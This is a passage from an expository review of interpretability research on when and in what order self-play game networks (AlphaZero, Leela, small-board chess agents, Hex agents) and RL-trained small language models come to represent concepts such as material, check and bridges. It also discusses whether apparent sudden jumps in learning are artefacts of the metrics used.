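Still, their explanation that tactics might come first because of search depth is plausible. A fork can win a rook within a few moves. The search can reach the position where the rook is gone and raise the value of the move that led there, and training then teaches the prior to favor such moves. A better pawn structure may decide the game only 40 moves later, far beyond what 800 simulations can reach. The value head has to learn its worth from the results of whole games, and while both sides are still blundering pieces, those results depend mostly on the blunders. If this explanation is right, much of AlphaZero's positional learning would come after step 128,000, the last checkpoint in the matches that Kramnik judged. That would fit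 his remark that the last two versions differed little in positional play, but the remark would also fit if the network had learned most of its positional play by step 64,000.

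## The same measurements in small-board chess, open-source engines and Hex

Because outside researchers cannot examine AlphaZero's networks, some have trained their own small programs or used public ones, and applied similar probes at successive checkpoints. They found human concepts in every program, but not always in the same order. In the board game Hex, the program could use concepts through its search before probes could find them in its network.

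### Chess on small boards

Patrik Hammersborg and Inga Strümke of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology used smaller boards to reduce the computation needed. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, they trained one agent on Silverman chess (4 by 5 squares) and another on Los Alamos chess (6 by 6). Both agents started from random weights and learned by self-play with MCTS, as AlphaZero did. The Silverman agent played 25,000 training games (100 iterations of 250) and the Los Alamos agent played 200,000 (400 iterations of 500). AlphaZero would have played about 2 million games by step 32,000 at the pace of its 2017 run.

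The 4-by-5 game is small enough that Hammersborg and Strümke could build its full search tree, and they found that perfect play leads to a draw. Their trained agent drew almost all its games against itself, which is consistent with near-perfect play, although two equally flawed players can also draw often.

They used the same kind of sparse probe as McGrath and colleagues, with the same score, on four yes/no concepts: whether the player to move has more material, whether it can capture the enemy queen, whether there is a mate threat, and whether it is in check. (They describe the mate threat in one place as a checkmate that is available and in another as one the opponent could deliver, so it is unclear whose attack they mean.)

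No archive of human games exists for these boards, so the researchers had all the checkpoints play one another, with some noise in the choice of moves, and labelled a random tenth of the positions. They continued until each concept had 250,000 positions where it was true and 250,000 where it was false, then held back a fifth of these for scoring. Every stage of training contributes some of the test positions, which is an advantage over the AlphaZero study, where even the weakest checkpoints had to process positions from expert games.

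On the 4-by-5 board, material came first. Probes could detect a threat to the enemy queen after about 30 iterations, or 7,500 games, and a mating attack after about 50, or 12,500 games. They detected check poorly throughout training, even though the agent learned to play the game about as well as anyone can. Hammersborg and Strümke had expected the network to need this concept to predict legal moves, and they suggest that it was hard to detect because only a small share of moves are legal on such a board. Alternatively, the network may hardly need the concept. AlphaZero's program removes illegal moves itself, and if theirs does too, the network can ignore check without breaking the rules.

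The 6-by-6 agent learned to represent check, and its score for check was still rising late in the run, after the agent had found a winning style of play. But probes could already detect a material advantage and a mate threat before any training. Someone with only the finished network would have attributed both to self-play. Suppose the score for the mate threat rose from 0.5 to 0.6 during training (invented figures). Only the increase of 0.1 would be evidence of learning, and there would be no point in training when the concept first appeared.

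Hammersborg and Strümke attribute these early scores to the network's size and its residual connections, which let information about the board survive blocks with random weights. The task is probably also easier, because the probe only has to predict which side is ahead, whereas McGrath and colleagues trained their probes to predict the size of the material difference. A rough count of material is often enough to tell who is ahead. It can't detect a mate threat, so the probe for that concept probably relied on something that tends to accompany one, such as an enemy queen near a poorly defended king.

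The 4-by-5 network has half as many filters per layer and no residual connections, and it needed training before a probe could detect the material advantage. The difference between the boards may only reflect how much of the input each untrained network preserves, so it does not show that material is easier to learn in one game than in the other.

### Accidental wins

Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that luck explains the order in which concepts develop on the smaller board. A new agent plays almost at random and wins only when it checkmates by accident, so the first concepts to develop should be those that make an accidental checkmate more likely. Having more pieces makes it more likely because they control more squares. The queen controls more squares than any other piece, which would explain why threats to it also matter early.

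The explanation fits the value regression for AlphaZero, in which material gained weight before mobility and king safety. It fits the mating attack less well. An available checkmate is much more closely connected to winning than an extra piece is, yet on the 4-by-5 board it became readable last. Random play would weaken that connection, since a player choosing at random among ten legal moves, one of which gives mate, wins on the spot only 10% of the time. But even an untrained agent does not play quite at random, because its search applies the rules and detects checkmate when it tries the move. With enough simulations to try every legal move, the search would find any mate in one. The mating attack may have become readable last because it is harder for a network to compute.

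The researchers did not report how often the side with more pieces won in the first few iterations of self-play, which would have tested their explanation. They also trained only one agent for each board, so another seed might have produced a different order.

### Checkpoints of an open-source engine

The pattern found on small boards may not hold in ordinary chess. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) studied Leela Chess Zero. Volunteers generate its self-play games on their own computers and send them to a central server for training. Leela's T30 networks have the same architecture as AlphaZero, with 20 residual blocks. The project publishes checkpoints from training as well as finished networks.

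Hammersborg and Strümke probed 12 checkpoints from the training run, spaced more closely early on. They added four concepts to their earlier list: whether the player's own queen is under threat, whether each side has two pawns on the same file (one concept per side), and whether both sides have rooks on an open file. A ninth set of positions had random labels, as a control.

The network first came to represent check strongly, and soon afterwards probes could detect threats to either queen. The network represented the pawn concepts more strongly in earlier layers than in later ones. Hammersborg and Strümke call the resemblance to the AlphaZero plots striking, but they judged it by eye. They report the same order in the journal version (Hammersborg and Strümke, 2024).

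Their work cannot confirm the timing of 32,000 steps. The number of games per iteration varied in Leela's training, so its checkpoints can't be matched directly to AlphaZero's. They did replicate the general shape of the plots, with scores that start low and then rise, at similar depths in the network. The replication is still useful because Leela's volunteers ran the training with their own code.

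Check was the first concept to emerge in Leela, but it developed slowly on the 6-by-6 board and barely appeared on the 4-by-5 board. The programs differ in size, architecture and number of games, and the probe positions differ too, so nobody can yet tell which of these differences matters. The results are at least evidence against a fixed order in which all self-taught chess programs learn concepts.

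Leela's public checkpoints would also let researchers repeat their interventions at successive points in training. So far they have used finished networks. Sandmann and colleagues, for instance, followed all 93 Stockfish concepts, far more than Hammersborg and Strümke used, through the layers of a trained network. They calculated how the moves favoured at each layer would change each concept, and found that most of these preferences hold steady from layer 6 to layer 10. Their results don't show when during training the preferences developed.

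### Hex: nine patterns and two kinds of test

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested both whether a probe could read each concept in a Hex-playing program and whether the program could use it. In Hex, two players take turns filling one empty cell on a board of hexagons. The first to connect their own two opposite sides with an unbroken chain of pieces wins.

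The researchers used AlphaZero-style agents that Andy Jones had trained to study how playing strength depends on computing power and board size. The main agent played on a 9-by-9 board, used an eight-layer network and ran 64 search simulations a move, compared with AlphaZero's 800. Black moves first in Hex and can always win with perfect play. Playing Black, the agent won 92% of its games against MoHex, a conventional program that plays perfectly on boards of this size.

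The nine concepts are patterns that Hex players teach to beginners. In the simplest, the bridge, two pieces have two empty cells between them, and filling either cell connects the pieces. If the opponent takes one cell, the player takes the other, so the connection is safe before it is complete. The crescent, trapezoid and span are larger patterns of the same kind, and an edge pattern connects a piece to the side of the board in the same way. Two more involve ladders, in which the players extend parallel rows along an edge. In a bottleneck, the defender can hold the attacker off. In an escape, a piece further along the row lets the attacker break through.

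The remaining two patterns mark moves to avoid. A dead cell cannot affect the result no matter who fills it, and a captured cell already effectively belongs to one player.

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues made 2,500 boards by placing the pattern at various positions and adding random enemy pieces. In the boards without the concept, they scattered the pattern's own pieces at random. Both kinds of board have the same number of pieces, so a probe cannot succeed just by counting them. This avoids a weakness of the chess studies, where a probe for mobility can score well by using material.

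They also used a stronger control than the random labels of the AlphaZero study. They applied the same random rearrangement of cells to every board, so that the shuffled boards held the same information but made no sense as Hex positions, and trained a second set of probes on the network's activations for these boards. A concept's selectivity is the difference in accuracy between the two sets of probes. If the probes are right 95% of the time on real boards and 65% on shuffled ones, the selectivity is 0.30.

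A linear probe on the raw input should do equally well on real and shuffled boards, because a weighted sum doesn't depend on the order in which the cells are listed. Its selectivity should therefore be about zero. Probes on higher layers can do better on real boards only if the network has learned something about how the cells fit together. One weakness is that the training data included nothing like a shuffled board, so the network's activations on shuffled boards may be unusually uninformative, which would make the selectivity look too high.

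For each concept, the researchers built 100 positions in which it decides the game, to test whether the agent used it. For example, in a test of the bridge, Black's two pieces connect to Black's sides of the board, and White's chain needs only one of the cells between them. White plays there, and Black has to take the other cell or lose. The researchers recorded separately whether the full search and the policy prior chose the right move. For dead and captured cells, they let the agent play on against itself and checked whether it ever filled one.

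The positions have to be forced because the agent's training loss rewards a win equally whether it takes three moves or thirty. In one position with a certain win, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. If the test had allowed slow wins, an agent that understood the bridge perfectly could have failed it by playing elsewhere.

### Search first, network later

Lovering and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the main agent at 21 checkpoints. Its play on the forced positions improved about halfway through training, and by the end it could use all seven helpful patterns to win. The search began to pass the tests before the policy prior did. The search's first improvement also came before the probe scores first rose 5% above their starting value, the researchers' threshold for improvement. Both kinds of score levelled off only near the end of training.

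The two ladder patterns are an exception. Probes detected them easily from early in training but with low selectivity, perhaps because ladders run along the edges of the board and can be arranged in fewer ways. Results were weakest for dead and captured cells. Probes detected them less well, and at the end of training the agent still made pointless moves in a quarter of these tests. A wasted move in a won game doesn't change the result, so training does little to discourage it.

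The order makes sense given what the search can do. Suppose filling the second cell of a bridge completes Black's chain. A simulation that tries this cell reaches a finished game, which the program scores as a win under the rules without using the network. Later simulations return to the cell, and the search picks it even if the prior gave it little weight. Training then moves the prior towards the search's choice and strengthens whatever activation patterns help the network reproduce it. Lovering and colleagues describe the concept as passing from the search into the network.

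They also point out that the order could have been different. The value head learns from game results, so the network could have learned to recognise bridges through its evaluation first, and the search could have benefited afterwards.

The tests may favour the search, though. In each one the game is nearly over, so even 64 simulations can reach the result. A bridge in the middle of an open board affects the result many moves later, so the search would depend much more on the network's evaluation there. The finding is therefore better evidence about patterns that win at once than about long-term planning.

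The agent's score for the correct move began to rise relative to other moves well before the agent passed the tests. Lovering and colleagues counted the positions in which that score was at least one standard deviation above the average for all moves. If the scores on an empty 9-by-9 board followed a bell curve, about 13 of the 81 cells would reach that level, so a move can meet this standard while a dozen others rank above it. For the bridge, the agent began to play the correct move reliably about 60% of the way through training.

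The researchers considered whether the early gain came from learning the shape of the board. The Hex network receives the board as a plain list of cells, and its design doesn't specify which cells are neighbours, whereas AlphaZero's convolutions have the geometry of the chessboard built in. For each cell, the researchers took the weights that connect it to the network's first layer and measured how similar they were to those of every other cell. The weights of neighbouring cells became more similar as training went on. By the 15th of 20 trained checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours.

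However, this similarity began to improve only about halfway through training, at about the same time as the concepts and after the first gains on the forced positions. The agent could use a bridge before its network had a map of the board, presumably because the search applies the rules directly and doesn't need one. Lovering and colleagues conclude that concepts of different complexity develop in parallel, with no obvious order or curriculum.

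Their error bars are a poor guide to how much a second training run would differ, because the three seeds vary the test boards and probes, and each agent comes from one training run. The researchers repeated the tests on three more of Jones's agents, with two, four and eight layers, and found similar patterns. They also caution that they did not show that failing to represent a concept on a given board causes an agent to fail to use it there.

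### What Hex adds to the chess timeline

The Hex results suggest that AlphaZero's probe dates may apply only to the network. McGrath and colleagues examined the network without the search, so their data cannot show whether the search acted on a concept before the network learned it. If chess works like Hex, the full program could have been winning undefended queens before step 32,000, when probes first read queen captures well. Leela's public checkpoints would allow a direct test of this by comparing how often the search and the network's prior take an undefended queen at each stage of training.

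In Hex, the program could act on a concept before probes could find it. An earlier chess result showed the opposite for the Maia-2 network, where probes could read the concepts even at low skill settings, at which the last layer did not use them well. A probe can therefore first find a concept before or after the program starts to play well with it.

Within each game, many concepts develop at about the same time. AlphaZero's probe scores rise near step 32,000, about 3% of the way through training, while the Hex concepts improve in the second half of training. These timings are hard to compare because researchers choose how long to train, and the Hex results come from a different network playing a different game on a 9-by-9 board.

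The results appear to conflict over the order in which concepts are learned. AlphaZero's evaluation came to rely on material before mobility, king safety and threats, and the 4-by-5 chess agent also represented material first. Hex has no counterpart to material, because pieces never leave the board and the players alternate, so their piece counts never differ by more than one. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that material comes early in chess because it is a crude but useful guide to who will win. If so, Hex lacks the concept that ought to come first.

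The Hex study's checkpoints may also have been too far apart to show the order in which concepts were learned. If they were evenly spaced, they were 5% of the run apart, which would be 50,000 steps in AlphaZero's million-step run. At that spacing, the regression's first trace of material at step 2,000 and the growth of mobility and king safety from step 32,000 would both have fallen between the first two checkpoints, and the concepts would have seemed to appear together. The Hex result is therefore evidence against large gaps between concepts, but not small ones.

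Results from the different games also agree to some extent on where in the network a concept is found. Lovering and colleagues call a Hex pattern short-term if playing it is enough to win, and long-term if its pieces do not yet connect to the sides of the board. Probes detect short-term patterns best in the last layers and long-term ones best in the middle layers. The researchers saw a similar split in the AlphaZero plots, where check is clearest in higher layers and material imbalance in lower ones. The match is loose, because the difference in the beginner's count of material becomes easier to detect in deeper layers of AlphaZero.

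AlphaZero's convolutions have a short reach, which can explain why attacks take several blocks to appear. That explanation does not apply to the Hex network, where each layer combines information from the whole board. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term patterns in Hex need more computation because they involve the whole chain from side to side, or that they appear near the output because they determine the next move. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) likens the Hex split to its own results on inverse scaling, where larger networks do worse on some positions.

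Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 Go games with written comments. They trained linear probes to predict terms in the comments from the activations of two Go networks with different architectures and training methods. The results give some further evidence that Go concepts can be read from network activations, but they cannot show when the concepts became readable because the networks were already trained.

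### Flat probes in language models

All the networks in these timelines began with random weights. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) studied what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a network that has already learned a great deal. They trained three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can work out the best moves in all of them.

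The prompt described the board, usually in words, and the model wrote some reasoning followed by a move. Training used group relative policy optimisation, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The models earned reward for a legal move, for the right format and, in the main task, for the best move. They did not use search. Training lasted 2,240 steps, and the researchers saved a checkpoint every 300 steps.

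The strongest model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, chose a best move in 8% of positions before this training and in 76% at its best afterwards. The structured answer format cannot account for the gain, because the researchers forced the untrained model to use the same format in the test where it scored 8%. In full games, the trained model drew all 16 against a small commercial model, whereas the untrained one forfeited 121 of 160 through illegal or unreadable moves.

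The probes hardly moved. Nagar and Tan trained linear probes on the activations at the last word of the prompt and scored them by AUC. For a yes/no property, this is the chance that the probe ranks a random position with the property above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the middle layer of the strongest model, the scores were:

| Property of the position | Before reinforcement learning | After |
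|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Whether legal play could reach it | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pattern along a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |

Scores for the first three properties could not have improved, since the model already encoded them perfectly. The score for the strategic situation could have risen, but it also stayed flat at the checkpoints in between, between 0.68 and 0.70 in this model and within similarly narrow ranges, with no upward trend, in the other two. A non-linear probe scored 0.75 before training and 0.73 after it. These scores are low but reflect more than noise, because probes that Nagar and Tan trained on shuffled labels never exceeded 0.56 for this property.

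Training did change how the model organised the information. In the middle layer, whose turn it was accounted for 15% of the variation along the activations' main direction before training and 6% afterwards, though probes could read it perfectly both times. The stage of the game accounted for about 20% both before and after.

An intervention on the trained model suggests that it chooses its move much later in the network. The researchers took 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one piece but had different best moves. At layer 25 of 28, they replaced the activations for one board with those for the other, and the model then played the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect.

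Probe scores at step 0 mean something different for a pretrained model. AlphaZero starts from random weights, so its step 0 scores measure what a probe can read about the board from an untrained network, and scores for mobility or king safety have far to rise. A language model has already learned to read text by step 0, and a description of the board in words gives the probe much of what it needs. Reinforcement learning can then improve play by making better use of that information. The probe curve stays flat and doesn't show when the network acquired the information, because that happened before the experiment began.

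AlphaZero probably went through a similar stretch, in which its play kept improving long after the probe score for Stockfish's total evaluation had levelled off. If McGrath and colleagues had started measuring at step 128,000, they too would have seen a flat score for that concept while play improved rapidly.

Differences other than pretraining could also help explain the flat scores. Tic-tac-toe may be too simple to require a general idea of strategy. The models also learned from the correct answers to single positions, not from games against an improving opponent as in self-play. Nagar and Tan read the activations before the model began to write its reasoning, and they acknowledge that this would miss anything it worked out while writing. Their negative results apply only to the seven kinds of property they tested.

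One way to distinguish between some of these explanations would be to train a small network from random weights on tic-tac-toe by self-play and probe it for the same properties. If probes became able to recover the strategic situation during training, the game would be rich enough to teach it, and the lack of change in the language models would more likely come from their pretraining or reward. If the network played perfectly but probes still could not recover the strategic situation, the game itself would be the more likely reason.

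## How sudden the change was, given the scales, metrics and training settings

Whether AlphaZero learned its concepts in a fixed order is a separate question from how fast it learned each one. A program could learn material before king safety and take hundreds of thousands of training steps over each, or it could learn both at the same time within a few thousand steps. Three terms distinguish these possibilities, and each implies different learning curves.

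Learning is gradual if an ability improves over a large part of training and no short stretch contains most of the gain. In that case, adding checkpoints where scores seem to jump reveals intermediate scores.

Learning is abrupt if an ability goes from nearly absent to nearly complete in a small part of training. The steep part of the learning curve stays short even when researchers add more checkpoints.

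Learning is stepwise if abilities develop in order, each building on earlier ones. The order should then be the same in every training run, and anything that delays an early ability should delay the ones that depend on it. Stepwise learning can be gradual or abrupt.

### Steps and doublings

The change looks abrupt as a share of the 1,000,000-step training run. Step 32,000 is 3.2% of the way through, and AlphaZero adopted standard openings between steps 25,000 and 60,000, which is 3.5% of the run.

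But the percentages depend on the length of the training run, which the researchers call arbitrary. The window from step 25,000 to step 60,000 would have covered 5% of the 2017 run of 700,000 steps, and 35% of a run of 100,000 steps. Training for longer afterwards could not have changed what the network did in that window.

Between steps 25,000 and 60,000, the number of training steps grew by a factor of 2.4, or about 1.26 doublings. There are about ten doublings between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, so this window takes up about an eighth of a logarithmic axis covering that range. The journal version plots AlphaZero's first moves on a logarithmic axis.

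| Change | Steps | Share of the run | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the rise of 1. e4 | 10,000, starting at about 25,000 | 1% | about 0.5 |
| Four popular replies to 1. e4 reach 80% of the prior | 25,000 to 60,000 | 3.5% | 1.3 |
| Probe for Stockfish's total score passes an r² of 0.75 | 16,000 to 64,000 | 4.8% | 2 |
| The same probe levels off | 16,000 to 128,000 | 11.2% | 3 |

Both ordinary and logarithmic axes of training steps can mislead. If a score rose by the same amount at every step, it would have made only 3% of its gain by step 32,000. A logarithmic axis would squeeze the second half of the gain into its last tenth, so steady learning would look like a late jump. If a score instead rose by the same amount with every doubling of the step count from step 1,000 onwards, it would make half of its gain before about step 32,000, the midpoint of the logarithmic axis. An ordinary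 axis would make that look like an early burst.

The total score fits neither pattern because its rise is limited to part of each axis, but that part spans three doublings. The rise of 1. e4 is by far the sharpest change in the table.

### What the checkpoints can resolve

The program saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, but neither version of the study lists in its text which ones the researchers probed. They probably probed at doublings, because nearly all the steps they give for the probes and the value weights are 1,000 times a power of two. Saving computation would be a good reason, since probing all 1,000 checkpoints for every concept and block would take 4.18 million regressions, compared with about 50,000 for a dozen checkpoints.

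If the plots include only checkpoints at successive doublings of the training step, they can't show how fast AlphaZero learned a concept between those checkpoints. Suppose a probe scores 0.1 at step 16,000 and 0.5 at step 32,000. The score could have risen by 0.025 every 1,000 steps, or jumped from 0.1 to 0.5 between steps 23,000 and 24,000. Both would produce the same plot. Probing the 15 checkpoints saved in between could show which happened.

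The spacing of the probes also affects the finding that many concepts emerge together. If one concept became readable at step 17,000 and another at step 31,000, both would first show up at step 32,000. The concepts may therefore have emerged in an order that the probes were too far apart to detect.

The curves for opening moves probably have finer resolution. Reading the prior takes only one pass through the network for each position and checkpoint, and the training steps the researchers cite for it, such as 25,000 and 60,000, aren't spaced by doubling. The best-resolved evidence of a fast change is therefore about AlphaZero's choice of moves rather than its concepts.

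### The training settings

A sudden change in the network could also come from a sudden change in its training. McGrath and colleagues drew each batch of 4,096 positions from a buffer holding the latest 1 million self-play positions. They took at most about 30 positions from a game, because neighbouring positions are similar.

At the start, the buffer contained only games that the untrained network had played. If AlphaZero had learned nothing useful until these games ran out, the timing of the rise would depend on the size of the buffer. But at 4,096 positions per step, training would use up the 1,000,000 initial positions in about 244 steps.

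That figure assumes that training uses each position once. As a rough check, the 2017 run produced 44 million games in 700,000 steps, or about 63 a step. At 30 positions a game, that is about 1,900 new positions a step, enough to replace the buffer in about 530 steps. By either estimate, the random games had left the buffer more than 20,000 steps before the openings began to change.

The learning rate doesn't explain the onset either. It was constant in the window from step 25,000 to step 60,000, since the first cut came at step 100,000 and the others at 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000. The first cut could have affected later changes. In the run that came to prefer the Berlin defence, the prior shifted to it after about 100,000 steps, just when the updates became ten times smaller. Smaller updates let a network settle on fine distinctions that larger ones keep disturbing, such as the choice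 between two nearly equal replies.

AlphaZero refreshed its self-play network every 1,000 training steps, so it had done so 25 times by step 25,000. The researchers warn that the onset of the change depends on the training configuration and would shift if the refreshes were more or less frequent.

The researchers don't say how much changing the refresh interval would shift the onset. If the onset depended only on the number of refreshes, refreshing every 500 steps would bring it forward to about step 12,500, and refreshing every 2,000 steps would delay it to about step 50,000. If it depended only on the number of weight updates, it would not move. The answer is probably in between, because better games help only if the network has had time to learn from them. The researchers tested none of these variants. They used the settings that had produced the strongest program in an earlier search,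 and they did not study settings that made it much weaker.

Counting refreshes of the self-play network is another way to measure speed. Steps 25,000 to 60,000 cover 35 successive networks, each trained on games played by slightly earlier ones. Even the rise of 1. e4 took about ten refreshes.

The resignation rule could have produced a real jump without any scheduled change in training. In 80% of the self-play games, a side resigned when its expected score fell to 5% or less, which corresponds to a value of −0.9. An untrained value head would rarely be so confident, so nearly all early games would run until mate, a draw or the limit of 512 half-moves. As the head learned that being a queen down usually loses, resignations would begin, games would become shorter, and hopeless positions would become rarer in the training data. The weight on material grew mainly between steps 10,000 and 30,000,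 so the rule may have begun to matter at about that time. This is a conjecture, and the average length of the self-play games at each checkpoint would help test it.

### Jumps that come from the metric

The way researchers score an ability can make steady progress look sudden. The best-known dispute about this concerns language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps come from the choice of metric.

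If a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. That is 3% when p is 0.5, 17% when p is 0.7 and 59% when p is 0.9. Although p rises by the same amount each time, a score that counts only complete answers stays low and then rises sharply. According to Quanta Magazine, when researchers rescored addition by how much of the digit sequence was correct, the improvement became gradual and predictable.

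The dispute is about models of different sizes, but the argument applies equally to checkpoints of one model. It is a weaker objection to AlphaZero's plots, because probe r², the value weights and the probability of a single move can all take intermediate values.

The probes for yes/no concepts use a threshold, since each answer is either right or wrong. But the researchers retrained these probes at every checkpoint, so the threshold moved along with the network. Suppose the probe's weighted sum follows a bell curve for "yes" positions and another of the same width for "no" positions, with their centres d standard deviations apart. If the threshold is halfway between the centres, the study's score is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. The score is 0.20 when d is 0.5, 0.38 when d is 1, 0.68 when d is 2 and 0.87 when d is 3. Because the score rises from the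 start and then flattens, this kind of threshold would not turn steady progress into a late jump.

The r² scores of the probes for continuous concepts could make a gradual change look somewhat more sudden. Without a penalty, r² is the square of the correlation between the probe's predictions and the concept. If the correlation rises evenly from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, r² rises slowly at first and then faster, from 0.01 to 0.09, 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81.

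The L1 penalty adds a true threshold. Take a probe with one activation, whose standard deviation is σ_z, and a concept with standard deviation σ_c. If their correlation is r, the weight that minimises the squared error plus λ|w| stays at exactly zero until r exceeds

t = λ / (2σ_zσ_c)

When the correlation r exceeds t, the score is r² − t². With λ = 0.01, σ_c = 1 and σ_z = 0.02, t is 0.25, so the score stays at zero until the correlation reaches 0.25. If the activation's standard deviation, σ_z, were 1, t would be 0.005, too small to notice.

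McGrath and colleagues don't report how much the activations varied at each checkpoint, so it is hard to say how much the probes' sparsity penalty, λ, affected the results. The penalty does matter when information is spread thinly across many activations, as the difference in material is in the raw input. A concept could become steadily more concentrated over thousands of training steps but appear in the plot only once a few activations carried enough of it to pass the penalty's threshold. Rerunning the probes with a smaller λ would show whether the rise starts earlier.

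For the Ruy Lopez, the researchers plotted lines of six half-moves and calculated each line's probability by multiplying the prior probabilities of its six moves. If each of those rises from 40% to 80%, the line's probability rises from 0.4% to 26%. The plots show each line's share among about ten lines, so the shares stay the same if all the lines gain by the same factor. But if AlphaZero shifts from one line to another, multiplying exaggerates the change. It is therefore less certain how quickly AlphaZero shifted to the Berlin Defence than how quickly it adopted 1. e4, which is a single move.

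### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Some jumps in language models' performance remain when researchers use continuous scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the closest parallel to the AlphaZero study, because it follows checkpoints within training. It scores them on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score (the summed squared error of the predicted probabilities). All three measures began to improve markedly once the model's training loss fell below a certain level.

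*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) uses a continuous measure of error, the largest loss on any single token of the answer, averaged over the test examples. If a model is sure of four digits of a five-digit sum and gives the correct fifth digit a probability of 10%, its error is −ln 0.1 = 2.3. At 50%, the error is 0.69, and marking whole answers right or wrong would hide much of that progress. The addition models still fell into two groups on this measure, good and bad, with few in between.

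*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. As the model learned the facts in them, even its loss on held-out text showed sharp transitions. A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of sudden change but not others. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues also allowed for some genuine discontinuities. That paper favours tracking several continuous measures at once and treats simultaneous breaks in them as evidence of real reorganisation.

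AlphaZero's probe scores, value weights and opening move probabilities all change substantially between about steps 16,000 and 64,000. This is reasonably good evidence that the change is not a metric artefact, because these measures distort progress in different ways and an artefact would have to arise separately in each. However, the measures share a cause, since the search that shapes the prior move probabilities depends on the value head. The range of steps is also wide enough that the changes may not have been simultaneous.

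Averaging can also hide jumps. The value weights in the journal paper are means over three seeds. If a weight jumped at step 28,000 in one run, 32,000 in another and 36,000 in the third, the mean would rise in three smaller jumps spread over 8,000 training steps. Plots of the separate runs would show whether the weight jumped or rose gradually in each.

### Signs before the rise

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. If such measures exist, the ability was developing while its score stayed flat.

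Plots of AlphaZero's opening moves leave out some of its early learning. The policy head has 4,672 outputs, of which only 20 are legal on the first move, so an untrained network that spread its probability evenly would give the legal moves 0.4% of it. According to McGrath and colleagues, the network begins to put most of its weight on legal moves while it is still learning from the initial random games. The plots don't show this change because they start from a uniform distribution over the 20 legal moves. The prior for the first move therefore looks unchanged for 25,000 steps, even though the network is learning during that time.

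The value head also changed early, as its weight on material was already distinguishable from zero at step 2,000. In Hex, too, the agent increasingly favored the correct move well before it could reliably play it. At least some abilities were therefore developing during the flat stretch before step 32,000, which counts against the most extreme kind of abruptness, in which nothing relevant changes until the jump. But knowing the legal moves is far from understanding king safety, and nobody has shown that these early changes made the later ones possible.

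### The puzzle objection

A reader of the preprint objected that if AlphaZero learned concepts step by step, its performance on certain kinds of puzzle should jump. A human beginner who learns to control the centre or castle early might improve suddenly in positions where that matters. The reader saw no such jumps in the plots.

The objection confuses the order in which a program learns concepts with the speed at which it learns each one. A program could learn material, then mobility, then king safety, each over 100,000 steps, without a jump in any puzzle score. The objection does cast doubt on the claim that AlphaZero learned individual concepts abruptly.

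The plots also can't rule out sudden jumps on particular kinds of position, because each point summarises tens of thousands of varied positions. If the network mastered each of ten kinds of mate threat instantly, at evenly spaced moments between steps 20,000 and 60,000, the overall score would climb in ten small steps. With checkpoints only at each doubling of the step count, that would look like an ordinary slope. Mixing positions can also make gradual change look sudden, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends separating easy and hard items before calling a change sudden.

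Neither version of the AlphaZero study reports puzzle results by concept over training. Jenner, Cruz and Sandmann and their colleagues used chess puzzles, but mainly tested finished networks. The closest thing to a test in chess is the AlphaZero preprint's comparison of tactical and positional openings, which the checkpoints played at about one second a move.

| Match | Openings | Later version won | Drawn | Later version lost | Elo difference | Wins per loss |
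|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 | 20 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 | 64 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 | 4.3 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 | 9.9 |

The last column gives wins per loss, calculated from the published percentages. By this measure, the later version gained far more in positional openings, while the Elo differences show a slightly larger gain in tactical ones. The results differ because wins per loss ignores draws. Neither measure is obviously right, so the test can't show which skill came first. It also can't show a sudden jump, because it has only three checkpoints, each with twice as many training steps as the one before.

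The Hex study came closer to meeting the objection, since each of its forced positions tests a single concept. The agent improved on most of the patterns at about the same stage of training, which is some evidence against a series of separate jumps at different times, though the study used few checkpoints and Hex is a different game from chess.

For chess, someone with the saved checkpoints could sort puzzles by the concept they require, such as an undefended queen or a back-rank mate, and run all 128 checkpoints up to step 128,000 on each set. The measure should be the log odds that the prior gives to the winning move, because counting solved puzzles would bring back the threshold problem. Each puzzle should also require only one concept. If a puzzle requires the network to notice a pin and count the material after an exchange, and it manages each with probability 0.3, it solves 9% of such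 puzzles, compared with 36% at 0.6 and 81% at 0.9. The puzzle score would accelerate even though both abilities had improved steadily.

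## Why knowledge might arrive in stages

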